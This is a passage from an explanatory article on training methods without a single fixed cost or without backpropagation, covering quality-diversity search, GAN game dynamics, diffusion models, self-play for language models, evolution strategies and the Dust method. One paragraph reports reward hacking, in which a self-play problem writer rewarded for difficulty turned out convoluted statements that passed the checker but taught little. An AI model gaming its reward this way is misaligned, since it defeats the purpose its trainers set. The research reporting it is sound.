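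Earle and colleagues also evolved a skull this way. When they changed its weights one at a time, the picture changed fairly smoothly and still looked like a skull, unlike the one trained by gradient descent. But no weight had a clear effect such as opening the mouth. So an automatic search without a target can avoid some of the disorder, but the rest of the organisation seems to have come from the human judges.

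### Combining novelty with quality

Most later work in this tradition still scores candidates but limits how it uses the scores. Such methods are called quality-diversity algorithms, and the best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring candidate found so far in each.

In a maze, for example, each cell could be a square of the floor, and the score could be how quickly a robot gets there. The algorithm picks a robot from any cell, mutates it and records where the new robot ends up. If no other robot holds that square, the algorithm keeps the new one. If another robot holds the square and took 40 seconds, a new robot that takes 35 replaces it. Neither has to compete with a robot that reached a different square in 10 seconds. A poor performer can therefore survive because it does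 something unusual, and its descendants may become the best in some other cell. Kumar and colleagues cite several experiments in which switching between goals like this improved both the quality and the variety of the solutions.

Other systems also invent the tasks. POET, which Stanley, Lehman and Clune helped to develop, generates obstacle courses together with simulated walkers that learn to cross them. From time to time, it tries out walkers from one course on another, in case an unrelated skill turns out to be useful. (Self-play, where a program practises against versions of itself, is another source of new tasks.)

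POET can keep producing courses that are new but pointless, just as a robot can wander around outside a maze. Language models can filter these out because they have learned a good deal about what people find interesting. OMNI uses a language model to choose which tasks are worth learning next, and its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses one to write new tasks as code. A separate program then learns each task by ordinary reinforcement learning.

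In these systems, the outer loop has no final target, while the inner loop still uses a cost function and often its gradient. This division fits the evidence from the mazes and Picbreeder, where fixed targets did the most harm when nobody knew the steps that led to them. But the outer loop then depends on the language model's judgment, which can go wrong, as Earle and colleagues' soda-can lids show. No one has established a way to train a large model itself like this. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no definitive candidate for combining open-ended search with gradient descent at that scale.

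## Adversarial networks and self-play: several cost functions and no common one

Training two networks against each other, as in the generative adversarial networks that Sutskever mentioned, is one way to use gradient descent without a fixed target. Each network's cost depends on what the other does, so there may be no single function that the pair descends.

### What each network minimises

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One network, the generator, turns random numbers into, for example, a picture of a face. The other, the discriminator, receives either a real photograph or a generated picture and returns the probability that it is real. The discriminator's cost is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, added up over one real and one generated picture. If it gives the photograph a 0.9 probability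 of being real and the generated picture 0.2, its cost is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 0.33.

In the simplest version, the generator's cost is the same number with the sign reversed. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in practice, in which the generator's cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that its picture is real, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. This cost has a steeper slope early in training. If the discriminator gives a bad fake a probability of only 0.01, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score is 0.99 in size, compared with 0.01 in the simplest version.

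The goal of training is an equilibrium in which neither network can lower its own cost by changing alone. Ideally, the generated pictures are then as varied and realistic as the photographs, and the discriminator can do no better than answer 0.5 every time. The discriminator's cost is about 1.39 and the generator's is 0.69. But an untrained discriminator that always answers 0.5 gives the same costs, so they don't show how far training has progressed.

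Training is also not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the proof that the game converges assumes that each player can change its outputs directly. Real training changes a network's weights instead, so the proof doesn't apply. Gidel and colleagues add that an equilibrium of this kind may not exist for real networks.

### The smallest adversarial game

The difficulty appears in the two-player game from the first section, where one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it. The slope of xy is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so with a step size of 0.1, the new x is x − 0.1y and the new y is y + 0.1x. The equilibrium is at (0, 0).

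From (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), (0.97, 0.299) and (0.940, 0.396). Their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% with each step. After about 63 steps, they have gone once around the equilibrium and are 1.37 times as far from it as at the start. With a step size of 0.01, the distance grows by only about 3% per lap, so the path is close to the circle that infinitely small steps would give.

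This game fails the strict test for a hidden cost function, because its cross-derivatives are −1 and +1, and on the circle it fails the lenient test too. (With larger steps, one function does fall throughout, the squared distance with its sign reversed, but that only measures how badly the search for the equilibrium is going.)

### Stopping the rotation

In the extragradient method, an old remedy, the players calculate where an ordinary step would take them, measure the slopes there, and then use those slopes to move from their original position. From (1, 0), an ordinary step leads to (1, 0.1). Using the slopes at that point, the players move from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), and the squared distance drops to 0.9901. This requires two gradient calculations per step, but Gidel and colleagues describe a variant that reuses an earlier gradient and needs only one. On small photographs, their methods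 improved two measures of image quality by 4 to 6%.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, developed a more general remedy. They tabulate how every player's slope changes with every weight, then split the table into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The symmetric part behaves like gradient descent on one function, called a potential, and the antisymmetric part produces rotation. The strict test amounts to checking that the antisymmetric part is zero. In the xy game, the symmetric part is zero instead. Balduzzi and colleagues use the antisymmetric part to calculate a correction, which they add to the players' gradients.

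In the xy game, the correction produces the inward spiral from the first section, which passes the lenient test. The extragradient method also produces an inward spiral, but a slower one.

| Update rule, starting at distance 1 with step size 0.1 | Distance after 10 steps | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 1.05 | 1.64 |
| The players take turns | about 1 | about 1 |
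| Extragradient | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Correction by Balduzzi and colleagues, at full strength | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

With the remedies, this pair's squared distance from the equilibrium always falls, but that function is neither player's cost. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their correction may make a player raise its own cost on the way. The correction also needs the right sign, since the wrong one can draw the players towards an unstable equilibrium. The table of slopes always splits in two, but *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that one can't generally split the game itself into a game with a potential and a game that only rotates.

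Even when plain gradient descent eventually converges, rotation slows it by requiring smaller steps. In another of their examples, the players minimise ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy. Any step size below 2 would converge without the xy terms, but with them the players spiral outwards unless the step size is below about 0.02.

Balduzzi and colleagues also trained a small adversarial pair on points from 16 clusters in a grid. With plain gradient descent, the generator covered only some of the clusters, a failure called mode collapse, and later jumped between clusters. With the correction, it learned all 16.

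### Diffusion models and the return to one cost

Adversarial networks produced the best artificial images until Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, reported better results with diffusion models. Researchers usually compare image generators by their Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which uses an image-recognition network to measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower is better. Dhariwal and Nichol reached an FID of 3.94 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. Their models also covered more of the variety in the photographs than adversarial networks did.

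To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a photograph and the network estimates that noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the cost as the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. If the program added 0.5 to a pixel and the network estimates 0.3, that pixel contributes 0.04. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens or hundreds of passes. There is no opponent, so all four assumptions of standard deep learning hold again, including a single fixed cost.

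The designers still had to choose that cost function. The usual version comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which simplified a cost function derived from probability theory by dropping the weights on its terms. Training then puts less emphasis on removing tiny amounts of noise and more on the harder task of removing larger amounts.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that adversarial networks fell behind partly because researchers kept using outdated network designs. If they are right, the decline of these networks is weaker evidence that a common cost function works better. Their version, R3GAN, changes the costs in two ways. The discriminator scores each generated picture relative to a real one, which discourages mode collapse. Its cost also includes a penalty if its output changes steeply when a picture changes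 slightly. In the xy game, such a penalty would add a multiple of y² to the second player's cost, which acts like friction and makes the players spiral inwards.

On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, training broke down when the penalty applied only to real images. When it applied to both real and generated images, networks trained with the traditional cost produced 693 of the kinds, and those trained with the new cost produced all 1,000. The stable costs then let Huang and colleagues modernise the networks.

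| Images | R3GAN, one pass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 by 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an older adversarial network (one pass) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 2.09 | 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model (79 passes) |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 2.09 | 2.91 for ADM, a diffusion model (250 passes) |

In shorter trial runs on faces, the new cost functions alone improved a stripped-down StyleGAN2's FID from 12.46 to 11.65. The modern network design then brought it to 7.05, accounting for most of the gain. R3GAN's ImageNet pictures were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, and Huang and colleagues had not tested it on large images or on generating pictures from text.

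Later work closed part of that gap. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports an FID of 2.18 in one pass. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached 1.94 with a very deep network, and stabilised training by encouraging the generator to settle on one way of matching noise to pictures. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has since reported a better score, 1.29 in one pass, with a non-adversarial method based on steepest descent over whole distributions of images.

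*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) combined the two approaches for text-to-image models. It started from trained diffusion models and used a single adversarial loss to turn them into generators that need only one pass. These scored better than the original models did with many passes. But training collapsed with one discriminator design, and with another, image quality first improved and then slowly declined.

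The decline seemed to happen because the discriminator saw every picture through the same random mixture of features. It separated real from generated pictures by a margin of about 5 with that mixture, but the margin fell to about 0 with a new one. The two networks had adapted to that particular mixture. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

The main attraction of an adversary in image generation was that nobody had to write down what makes a picture realistic. Diffusion models showed that a simple written cost could also produce realistic pictures, and more reliably. The remaining advantage of an adversary is mostly speed, and newer methods without one are competing on that too.

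### AlphaZero and the moving opponent

The best-known example of self-play is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It starts with random weights and the rules of the game, and repeats the following loop:

1. For each position, a network estimates how promising every legal move is and who will win, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
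2. A search uses these estimates to explore likely continuations, which gives a better estimate of the best moves.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Gradient descent trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the final result.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

AlphaZero beat the leading chess program Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could learn chess, shogi and Go, and says AlphaZero showed that a program can be both general and strong.

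In self-play, the formula for the cost stays the same, but the values the network should predict change as its opponent improves. Suppose an opening trap wins 80% of games against the current version and loses the rest. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the correct value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Once the network learns to avoid the trap, the same opening may win only 40% of games, and the correct value becomes −0.2. The earlier prediction of 0.6 is now an error, even though the network plays better. The average result can't measure progress either, because every win for one side is a loss for the other, so researchers have to test the network against other programs or earlier versions of itself.

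In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the games stay instructive and nobody has to collect harder ones. But the learner can cycle through strategies without improving, as populations do in rock-paper-scissors. This is less of a risk in chess, shogi and Go because every position has a definite result under perfect play. Nobody knows most of these results, but they don't depend on the current opponent, and the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Lasting progress is therefore likely, but not guaranteed.

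### Language models that set their own problems

In similar systems for language models, one role proposes problems and the other solves them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles on programming puzzles and checked its answers by running the code. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved a quarter of the time gives the proposer 0.75.

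The method raised the average mathematics scores of two models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, even though they had practised only on code. (The models had already learned from human text, so "zero" refers to the practice problems.)

Zhao and colleagues write the goal as one sum of the proposer's and solver's rewards, but training doesn't follow the full gradient of this apparent common cost function. The roles partly conflict, because the reward for proposing a puzzle drops to zero when the solver masters it. The training step takes the proposer's reward as given and leaves out how a better solver will change it.

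Reward hacking is a further problem in longer runs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements, with a program checking the proofs. When they rewarded the problem-writing role only for difficulty, it eventually produced long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of these had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original set. The solver could prove many of them but learned little from doing so. The proof checker couldn't prevent this because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether the statement is worth proving.

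Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, which is an unchanging copy of the model that scores how relevant and clearly written each problem is. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The estimated long-run success rate was slightly higher with the guide (67.1%) than without it (65.5%). Freezing the problem writer also prevented the collapse but worked less well, because the solver soon mastered every problem the frozen writer could produce.

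Without an outside checker, self-play can leave a model worse than when it started. R-Zero, an earlier system, treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards questions on which about half of the solver's attempts agree. Ambiguous or contradictory questions easily produce disagreement. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The model's mathematics score rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, but after ten rounds it was 11.57 points below where it started.

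Their replacement, R-Quest, first uses labels from a stronger model to teach the solver to reject flawed questions. It also penalises repeated types of question. After ten rounds, its score was 5.75 points higher than at the start. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to images, reports that accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, but five rounds may be too few to show whether the gains last.

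Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, starting both networks from random weights. A generator writes short programs in a language much like the one in the BFF experiments, and a learner predicts their output one byte at a time. Rewarding the generator for difficulty would fail, because nothing is harder to predict than random bytes and they teach the learner nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare the learner's gradient on a new sequence with the direction its weights have moved over the second half of training so far. The generator gets a high reward for a sequence that still has something to teach and builds on what the learner has been able to learn.

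The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, music and speech improved steadily with more compute. They improved much faster than when it trained on programs from a fixed random source. The generator wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. Training on artificial grammars still worked better for text and code. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

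With self-play, the researchers did not have to choose the training sequences, but they still had to decide what makes a sequence useful. They chose this reward after trying several others on a small scale.

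## Pretraining language models without backpropagation

Self-play changes what a network learns from, but the network still learns by backpropagation. Several research groups have tried to train language models without backpropagation while keeping the usual cost, the cross-entropy of the next token. Their methods make random changes to the network, run it forward and measure how the cost changes.

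One attraction of training without backpropagation is greater freedom in designing the network. Backpropagation needs the network to be differentiable, which means the computer can calculate how a small change in any part affects the output. A network that rounds to whole numbers or calls an outside program does not meet this requirement, but a method that only measures the cost can still train it.

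### Estimating a slope from random changes

Evolution strategies, the best-known methods of this kind, make random changes to the weights, multiply each change by the resulting score, and average the products. After rescaling, this average estimates the gradient.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, currently 1, and its score is −θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Raising θ by 0.1 gives a score of −1.21, and lowering it by 0.1 gives −0.81. Multiplying the first score by +1 and the second by −1 gives −1.21 and +0.81, which average −0.2. Dividing by the size of the change, 0.1, gives −2, which is exactly the true slope at θ = 1. The method therefore lowers θ towards 0.

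Neither measurement is useful alone. The first would give an estimate of −12.1 and the second +8.1. This is why many versions of the method try every change in both directions.

### Why the noise grows with the number of weights

Having many weights adds a second kind of noise. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and only the first affects the score, with a slope of 1. The program nudges every weight up or down at random, and the score goes up. The score doesn't show which weight was responsible, so the program calculates each slope as if that weight alone had caused the whole change. The estimate for the first weight is correct, but the other 999 get a slope of +1 or −1 when their true slope is 0.

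Averaging over 100 random changes shrinks each of these errors to about 0.1, but their squares still add up to about 10, compared with 1 for the true slope. The noise falls to the size of the signal only after about 1,000 changes, as many as there are weights.

*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) explains that a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many trials for an equally good estimate of the gradient. Each trial also takes about ten times as much computing, so one step takes about 100 times as much. Backpropagation avoids this problem.

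### From small networks to large language models

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) made evolution strategies popular for training networks to act in simulated environments. The trials are independent, so many computers can run them in parallel. If every computer can recreate the others' random changes, they only need to send each other the scores. Salimans and colleagues used at most 1,440 trials per update.

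Researchers then applied such methods to fine-tuning, in which a trained language model learns a further task. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues used one random direction and two measurements per update, mainly to save memory. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues adjusted all of a language model's weights with evolution strategies. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, their models did better than models trained with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning from graded answers. The evolution strategies updates used on the order of a hundred different random changes, though the models had far more weights.

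The argument about noise suggests that this should hardly work. *Neural Thickets* (2026) proposes that it does because settings good at particular tasks are dense around a pretrained model's weights. Its algorithm, RandOpt, tests random settings near those weights and combines the predictions of those it selects. Pretraining starts from random weights, which may not have such good settings nearby. *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (2025) also finds that the gradient's information is spread across many directions during pretraining, so a search that covers only a few may miss some of it.

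*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes very large numbers of trials practical. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and an ordinary evolution strategy draws a random number for each weight in every trial. EGGROLL can instead draw one number per input and one per output, a total of 8,192, and change each weight by the product of the numbers for its input and output. Every trial then uses the same unchanged weights plus a correction that takes little computation, which suits graphics processors. For models with a billion weights, this made training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

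Each trial can therefore explore only a very restricted kind of change, but the average over many trials doesn't have this restriction. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves that EGGROLL recovers the exact gradient when the score is quadratic, as in the example with −θ². Kaya and Hashemi also calculate that, for a layer 4,096 wide, the restriction adds only about 0.1% to the sampling noise if the score is roughly linear nearby. Their variant needs one measurement per direction instead of EGGROLL's two. They tested it in 14 fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It did better than EGGROLL in 11 settings and significantly worse in none.

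Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small language model from scratch. It stores all its weights as 8-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers that grow too large. This design is poorly suited to backpropagation. They raised the number of trials per update from 2 to 1,048,576. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer they trained with backpropagation.

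That comparison favours EGGROLL, because the transformer learned by plain gradient descent without the refinements developers normally use. The two networks also had different designs. But the experiment shows that a language model can learn from random changes alone, even when made of parts that backpropagation handles poorly.

Chaubard and colleagues address the noise differently, by splitting the model into experts. Each expert trains on its own cluster of the data with its own cost function, so changes in one don't disturb the measurements for another. With 8.44 million parameters and about 150 GPU hours, two experts reached a test loss of 1.76 nats per byte. Undivided networks reached 2.00 to 2.11 with the same basic method and 2.21 with EGGROLL. However, the experts can't learn shared representations. The method also gives up a second assumption of standard deep learning, that one cost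 function trains the whole system.

### How Dust works

In October 2026, the small research lab Q Labs released a method called Dust. *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind to compete with backpropagation at pretraining transformers. During its trials, Dust leaves the weights unchanged and adds random noise to the activations, the numbers each layer passes on. This idea, called node perturbation, is decades old. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows how to use it to measure the gradient for one layer of a deep network at a time.

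The single-weight network from the first section shows why noise in the activations is enough to find a weight's slope. Its weight is 1, its input is 2 and its target is 6, so it outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. Adding 0.1 to the output lowers the error to 15.21, and subtracting 0.1 raises it to 16.81. The slope with respect to the output is (15.21 − 16.81)/0.2 = −8. Multiplying this by the input gives −16, the same slope for the weight as ordinary calculus gave.

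In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of unknown slopes from a million to a thousand for each token. The last multiplication, which takes very little compute, then gives the million slopes for the weights. Backpropagation ends with the same multiplication, so Dust only replaces the part that finds the slopes for the outputs.

The second saving comes from the tokens. Dust gives every token its own noise, so a single forward pass over thousands of tokens carries out thousands of small experiments. Dahal and colleagues call this a virtual population, because nobody has to build thousands of altered copies of the network. An update works roughly as follows:

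1. The program runs the network without noise and stores the results.
2. It runs the network again with noise in one type of layer.
3. It rewards each token's noise according to how much the prediction at that token improved, plus a discounted share of the improvement at later tokens.
4. It repeats this with fresh noise and averages the noise, weighted by the rewards, to estimate the slopes for the layer's outputs.
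5. It multiplies these slopes by the layer's inputs and passes the result to an ordinary optimiser.

A token's reward includes its noise's effect on later predictions, because a transformer's attention layers let later tokens draw on earlier ones. If the noise improves the token's own prediction by 0.2 and the next one by 0.1, and the discount is 0.5, the reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Attention also makes the measurements less reliable, since each token's loss reflects the noise in earlier tokens as well as its own.

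机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, describes several ways in which Dust limits this interference. For the parts inside an attention layer, for instance, Dust measures how the noise changes the layer's output and compares that with the slopes already estimated there, without using the final loss. This borrows a little from backpropagation, which also uses the slopes at a layer's output to work out those further in.

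Activation noise and weight noise are related. *An Educated Guess* (2026) derives a single family of estimators that ranges from ordinary weight perturbation to something close to node perturbation.

### What Dust achieved

Dahal and colleagues trained transformers with 2 million to 243 million parameters on text from the web. According to 机器之心, Dust did better with 64 rounds of noise than EGGROLL with 16,384 trials. Dahal and colleagues estimate, partly by extrapolating their curves, that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than a transformer version of EGGROLL.

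How Dust compares with backpropagation depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. With plain gradient descent, Dust matched backpropagation when it used enough noise samples and beat it in several settings, though some of those wins are extrapolations too. With AdamW, a version of the popular optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, Dust did worse than backpropagation. The AdamW result is better evidence of whether Dust could replace backpropagation, because plain gradient descent is a weak way to train transformers.

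A replication by SOTAAZ Lab supports this reading. It largely reproduced the results for plain gradient descent and a single pass through the data, but found only a small gap between the two methods. With a better optimiser or more passes through the same data, backpropagation clearly performed better and used far less compute.

Larger networks should need more trials according to the argument about noise, but the 243-million-parameter model surprisingly beat one with 2 million parameters at most population sizes. Larger models also gained more from extra noise samples. Part of the reason is that node perturbation adds noise to activations, which grow in number more slowly than weights. Dahal and colleagues suggest that a larger network may also have a search space with a better shape. However, larger models normally predict text better, so a lower loss doesn't prove that Dust estimated the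 larger model's gradient more accurately.

Dust has not been tested at anything near the scale of ordinary pretraining. Its longest training runs used 20 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 750,000 times as many. Dust would also have to use several orders of magnitude less compute before it could replace backpropagation.

### The Noise contest

Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) invites other people to improve on Dust in a contest. Everyone trains the same 37.7-million-parameter transformer on the same 10 million tokens, for at most one pass. Entrants may use any learning algorithm except backpropagation, whether automatic or written by hand. One track rewards the lowest loss on unseen text, and the other rewards the shortest time to reach a loss of 4.2.

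In ten days, entrants cut the time from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, a speedup of about 4,000 times, and lowered the best loss from 4.167 to 3.676. Because the loss is a logarithm, it converts to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Training method | Validation loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Dust with AdamW, at the start | 4.167 | 1.6% |
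| Backpropagation with Adam | 3.769 | 2.3% |
| Best entry without backpropagation, after ten days | 3.676 | 2.5% |
| Backpropagation with the same optimiser as the best entry | below 3.676 | above 2.5% |

The last row matters most because the best entry overtook backpropagation with Adam, but backpropagation was still ahead when it used the entry's optimiser. So at least part of the progress came from making better use of the gradient, which helps both methods.

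Much of the rest came from using less randomness. One entrant replaced Dust's random noise with a fixed cycle of plus and minus signs known as Hadamard patterns. Suppose two neurons have slopes of 3 and −1. Raising both by one unit changes the score by 2, and raising the first while lowering the second changes it by 4. The average of 2 and 4 gives the first slope, 3, and half their difference, (2 − 4)/2, gives the second, −1. These two measurements give both slopes exactly, without the noise that random changes would add. Q Labs credits this step with the jump in both tracks.

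Another entrant measured the slopes once at the top of the network and sent them directly to every block. This shortcut is reasonable because each block of a transformer adds its result to a running total that continues to the top. The method resembles backpropagation with most of the calculation left out.

Q Labs had hoped for another thousandfold improvement on Dust but did not expect one within ten days. It says that most of the records refine earlier ones and suit this particular setting, and that larger models will need more fundamental changes. It has since announced that both tracks will move to 30 million tokens.

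### Whether differentiability is a crutch

Q Labs aims to do more than match backpropagation. Dahal and colleagues appeal to Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that can use more computing eventually beat methods built on clever assumptions. They regard differentiability as one of those assumptions. It makes learning efficient while computing is scarce, but restricts which networks people can train once computing is plentiful. They also think gradient methods explore possible weight settings poorly, which might explain why networks need so much data.

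Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017. An earlier version learned faster at first because it started from human games, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it by learning only from self-play. The analogy is weak because AlphaGo Zero still trained its network by gradient descent, even though it used no human games. Backpropagation is itself a general method that has kept improving with more computing power, and Sutton's own plan for agents that learn continually relies on it.

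Dust's behaviour also counts against the idea that more computing will let it outperform backpropagation. Dahal and colleagues find, in tests of up to a billion tokens, that its estimates align more closely with backpropagation's gradient as the number of noise samples grows. They call this encouraging, and it is for anyone who wants a substitute for backpropagation. But if extra computing mainly brings the estimate closer to that gradient, it only approximates what a single backward pass already provides. Any advantage would have to come from the remaining difference between the estimate and the gradient.

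The claim about data has little support so far either. In SOTAAZ Lab's replication, backpropagation pulled ahead when it could go through the same data several times, as it would when data is scarce and computing isn't. Before Dust, Q Labs had reported about a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency over a baseline by training several models on the same data, having them learn from one another and combining their predictions. That result suggests that extra computing can help when data is limited, but it isn't evidence that using gradients limits data efficiency.

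The argument is more convincing for networks that backpropagation can't train well, such as the integer model that Sarkar and colleagues built. If a much better design needs rounding, outside programs or other non-differentiable steps, researchers could have missed it because they usually train with backpropagation. Nobody has yet shown such a design beating the best differentiable ones at language.

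### When evolution becomes gradient descent

Dust and EGGROLL resemble gradient descent because they are designed to estimate a gradient. In 2021, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues found the same resemblance in a simpler kind of evolution, which changes all of a network's weights slightly at random and keeps the change if the cost doesn't rise. Otherwise it goes back to the old weights and tries again. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small changes, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. The noise cancels out when averaged over many independent runs.

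The reason is that every small mutation moves the network a little uphill or a little downhill, and the rule rejects those that go uphill. In every other direction, a mutation is equally likely to move the network either way. Suppose there are 1,000 weights and a typical mutation changes each by 0.01. An accepted mutation then moves the network about 0.008 downhill on average and about 0.32 sideways. A single step looks almost random, but over many steps the sideways movements tend to cancel and the downhill ones add up.

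This weakens the contrast between evolution and gradient descent, but only where there is a fixed cost function, and natural selection often has none. It also doesn't cover recombination of different candidates, or mutations with large effects, such as the harmful one that preceded EQU in Avida.

When the random changes to the weights are large enough, evolution strategies can also reach a different solution from gradient descent. Lehman, Stanley and two colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an evolution strategy maximises the average score of all the altered networks, whereas gradient descent improves the score of a single network. Suppose one setting of a robot's controller scores 100 but drops to 20 after a typical random change, while another scores 80 and drops only to 78. Gradient descent can settle on the first, but an evolution strategy with changes of that size would favour the second.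 In their experiments with a simulated humanoid learning to walk, networks trained by evolution strategies withstood random changes to their weights better than networks trained by a gradient method.

That preference for robust solutions distinguishes evolution strategies from gradient descent and might be useful, but it is hard to keep in a large network. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the update approaches the ordinary gradient if the random changes shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. If they shrink more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth scores. At exactly that rate, evolution strategies can remain stable and still differ from gradient descent.

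## Mice learning a task whose cost function the experimenters set

Many neuroscientists have long believed that the brain can't use backpropagation, because living cells couldn't carry out the backward pass. Theorists have since found ways around most of the obstacles. In February 2026, a team led by Mark Harnett at MIT reported in *Nature* that individual neurons in a mouse's cortex receive feedback that fits their own role in a task. Backpropagation also gives each neuron its own feedback, whereas chemical signals such as dopamine reach large groups of neurons at once.

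### Why backpropagation seemed impossible in the brain

In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), the biologist Francis Crick complained that most of the new neural networks were "unrealistic in important respects." In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues agree with the early critics that backpropagation relies on information that a connection in the brain doesn't have, because that information is elsewhere or arrives at the wrong time.

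The two-weight network from the first section, with an input of 2, weights of 1 and 2 and a target of 6, illustrates the problem of place. Backpropagation multiplies the output's slope of −4 by the second weight to get the middle value's slope of −8. A computer can look up the second weight. In the brain, a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, in only one direction, so the error has to come back through a different synapse. That synapse would also need a strength of 2 and would have to change whenever learning changes the forward one. Biologists know of no mechanism that copies strengths from one synapse to another. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

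The error is available only after activity has passed through the whole network, and by then new sights and sounds may have changed that activity. A computer avoids this problem by storing the activity and alternating between a forward phase and a backward phase. When it trains a network on sequences, it stores the activity from every moment and works through it in reverse, which is even harder to imagine in a brain.

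### Random backward connections

*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. Its method, feedback alignment, gives the backward connections fixed random strengths.

If the backward connection in the example has a strength of 0.5 instead of 2, the slope for the first weight is −4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4 instead of −16. The slope is too small in magnitude, but its sign is right, so the weight still moves in the right direction. With a strength of −0.5, the slope is +4 and the weight moves in the wrong direction.

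This network still learns if the steps are small. The first weight falls from 1 to below zero, and the output drops from 4 to −4. But once the value in the middle is negative, a lower second weight brings the output closer to the target, so the second weight falls until it is negative too. The output then climbs to 6, with weights of about −2.10 and −1.43. The forward weights have adapted to the random feedback, which is now useful because the second weight has the same sign as the backward connection.

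*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* cites earlier work reporting that, in larger networks, random feedback can come to produce the same weight changes as backpropagation after a few passes through the training data. But von Hünerbein and colleagues report that several studies found it performed poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks. A network also may not recover if a backward connection starts with the wrong sign. In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026) tried random feedback in a chain of two model neurons. The backward connection started with the wrong sign in about half the runs, and the final errors were high on average and varied widely.

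### Backward connections that learn to match

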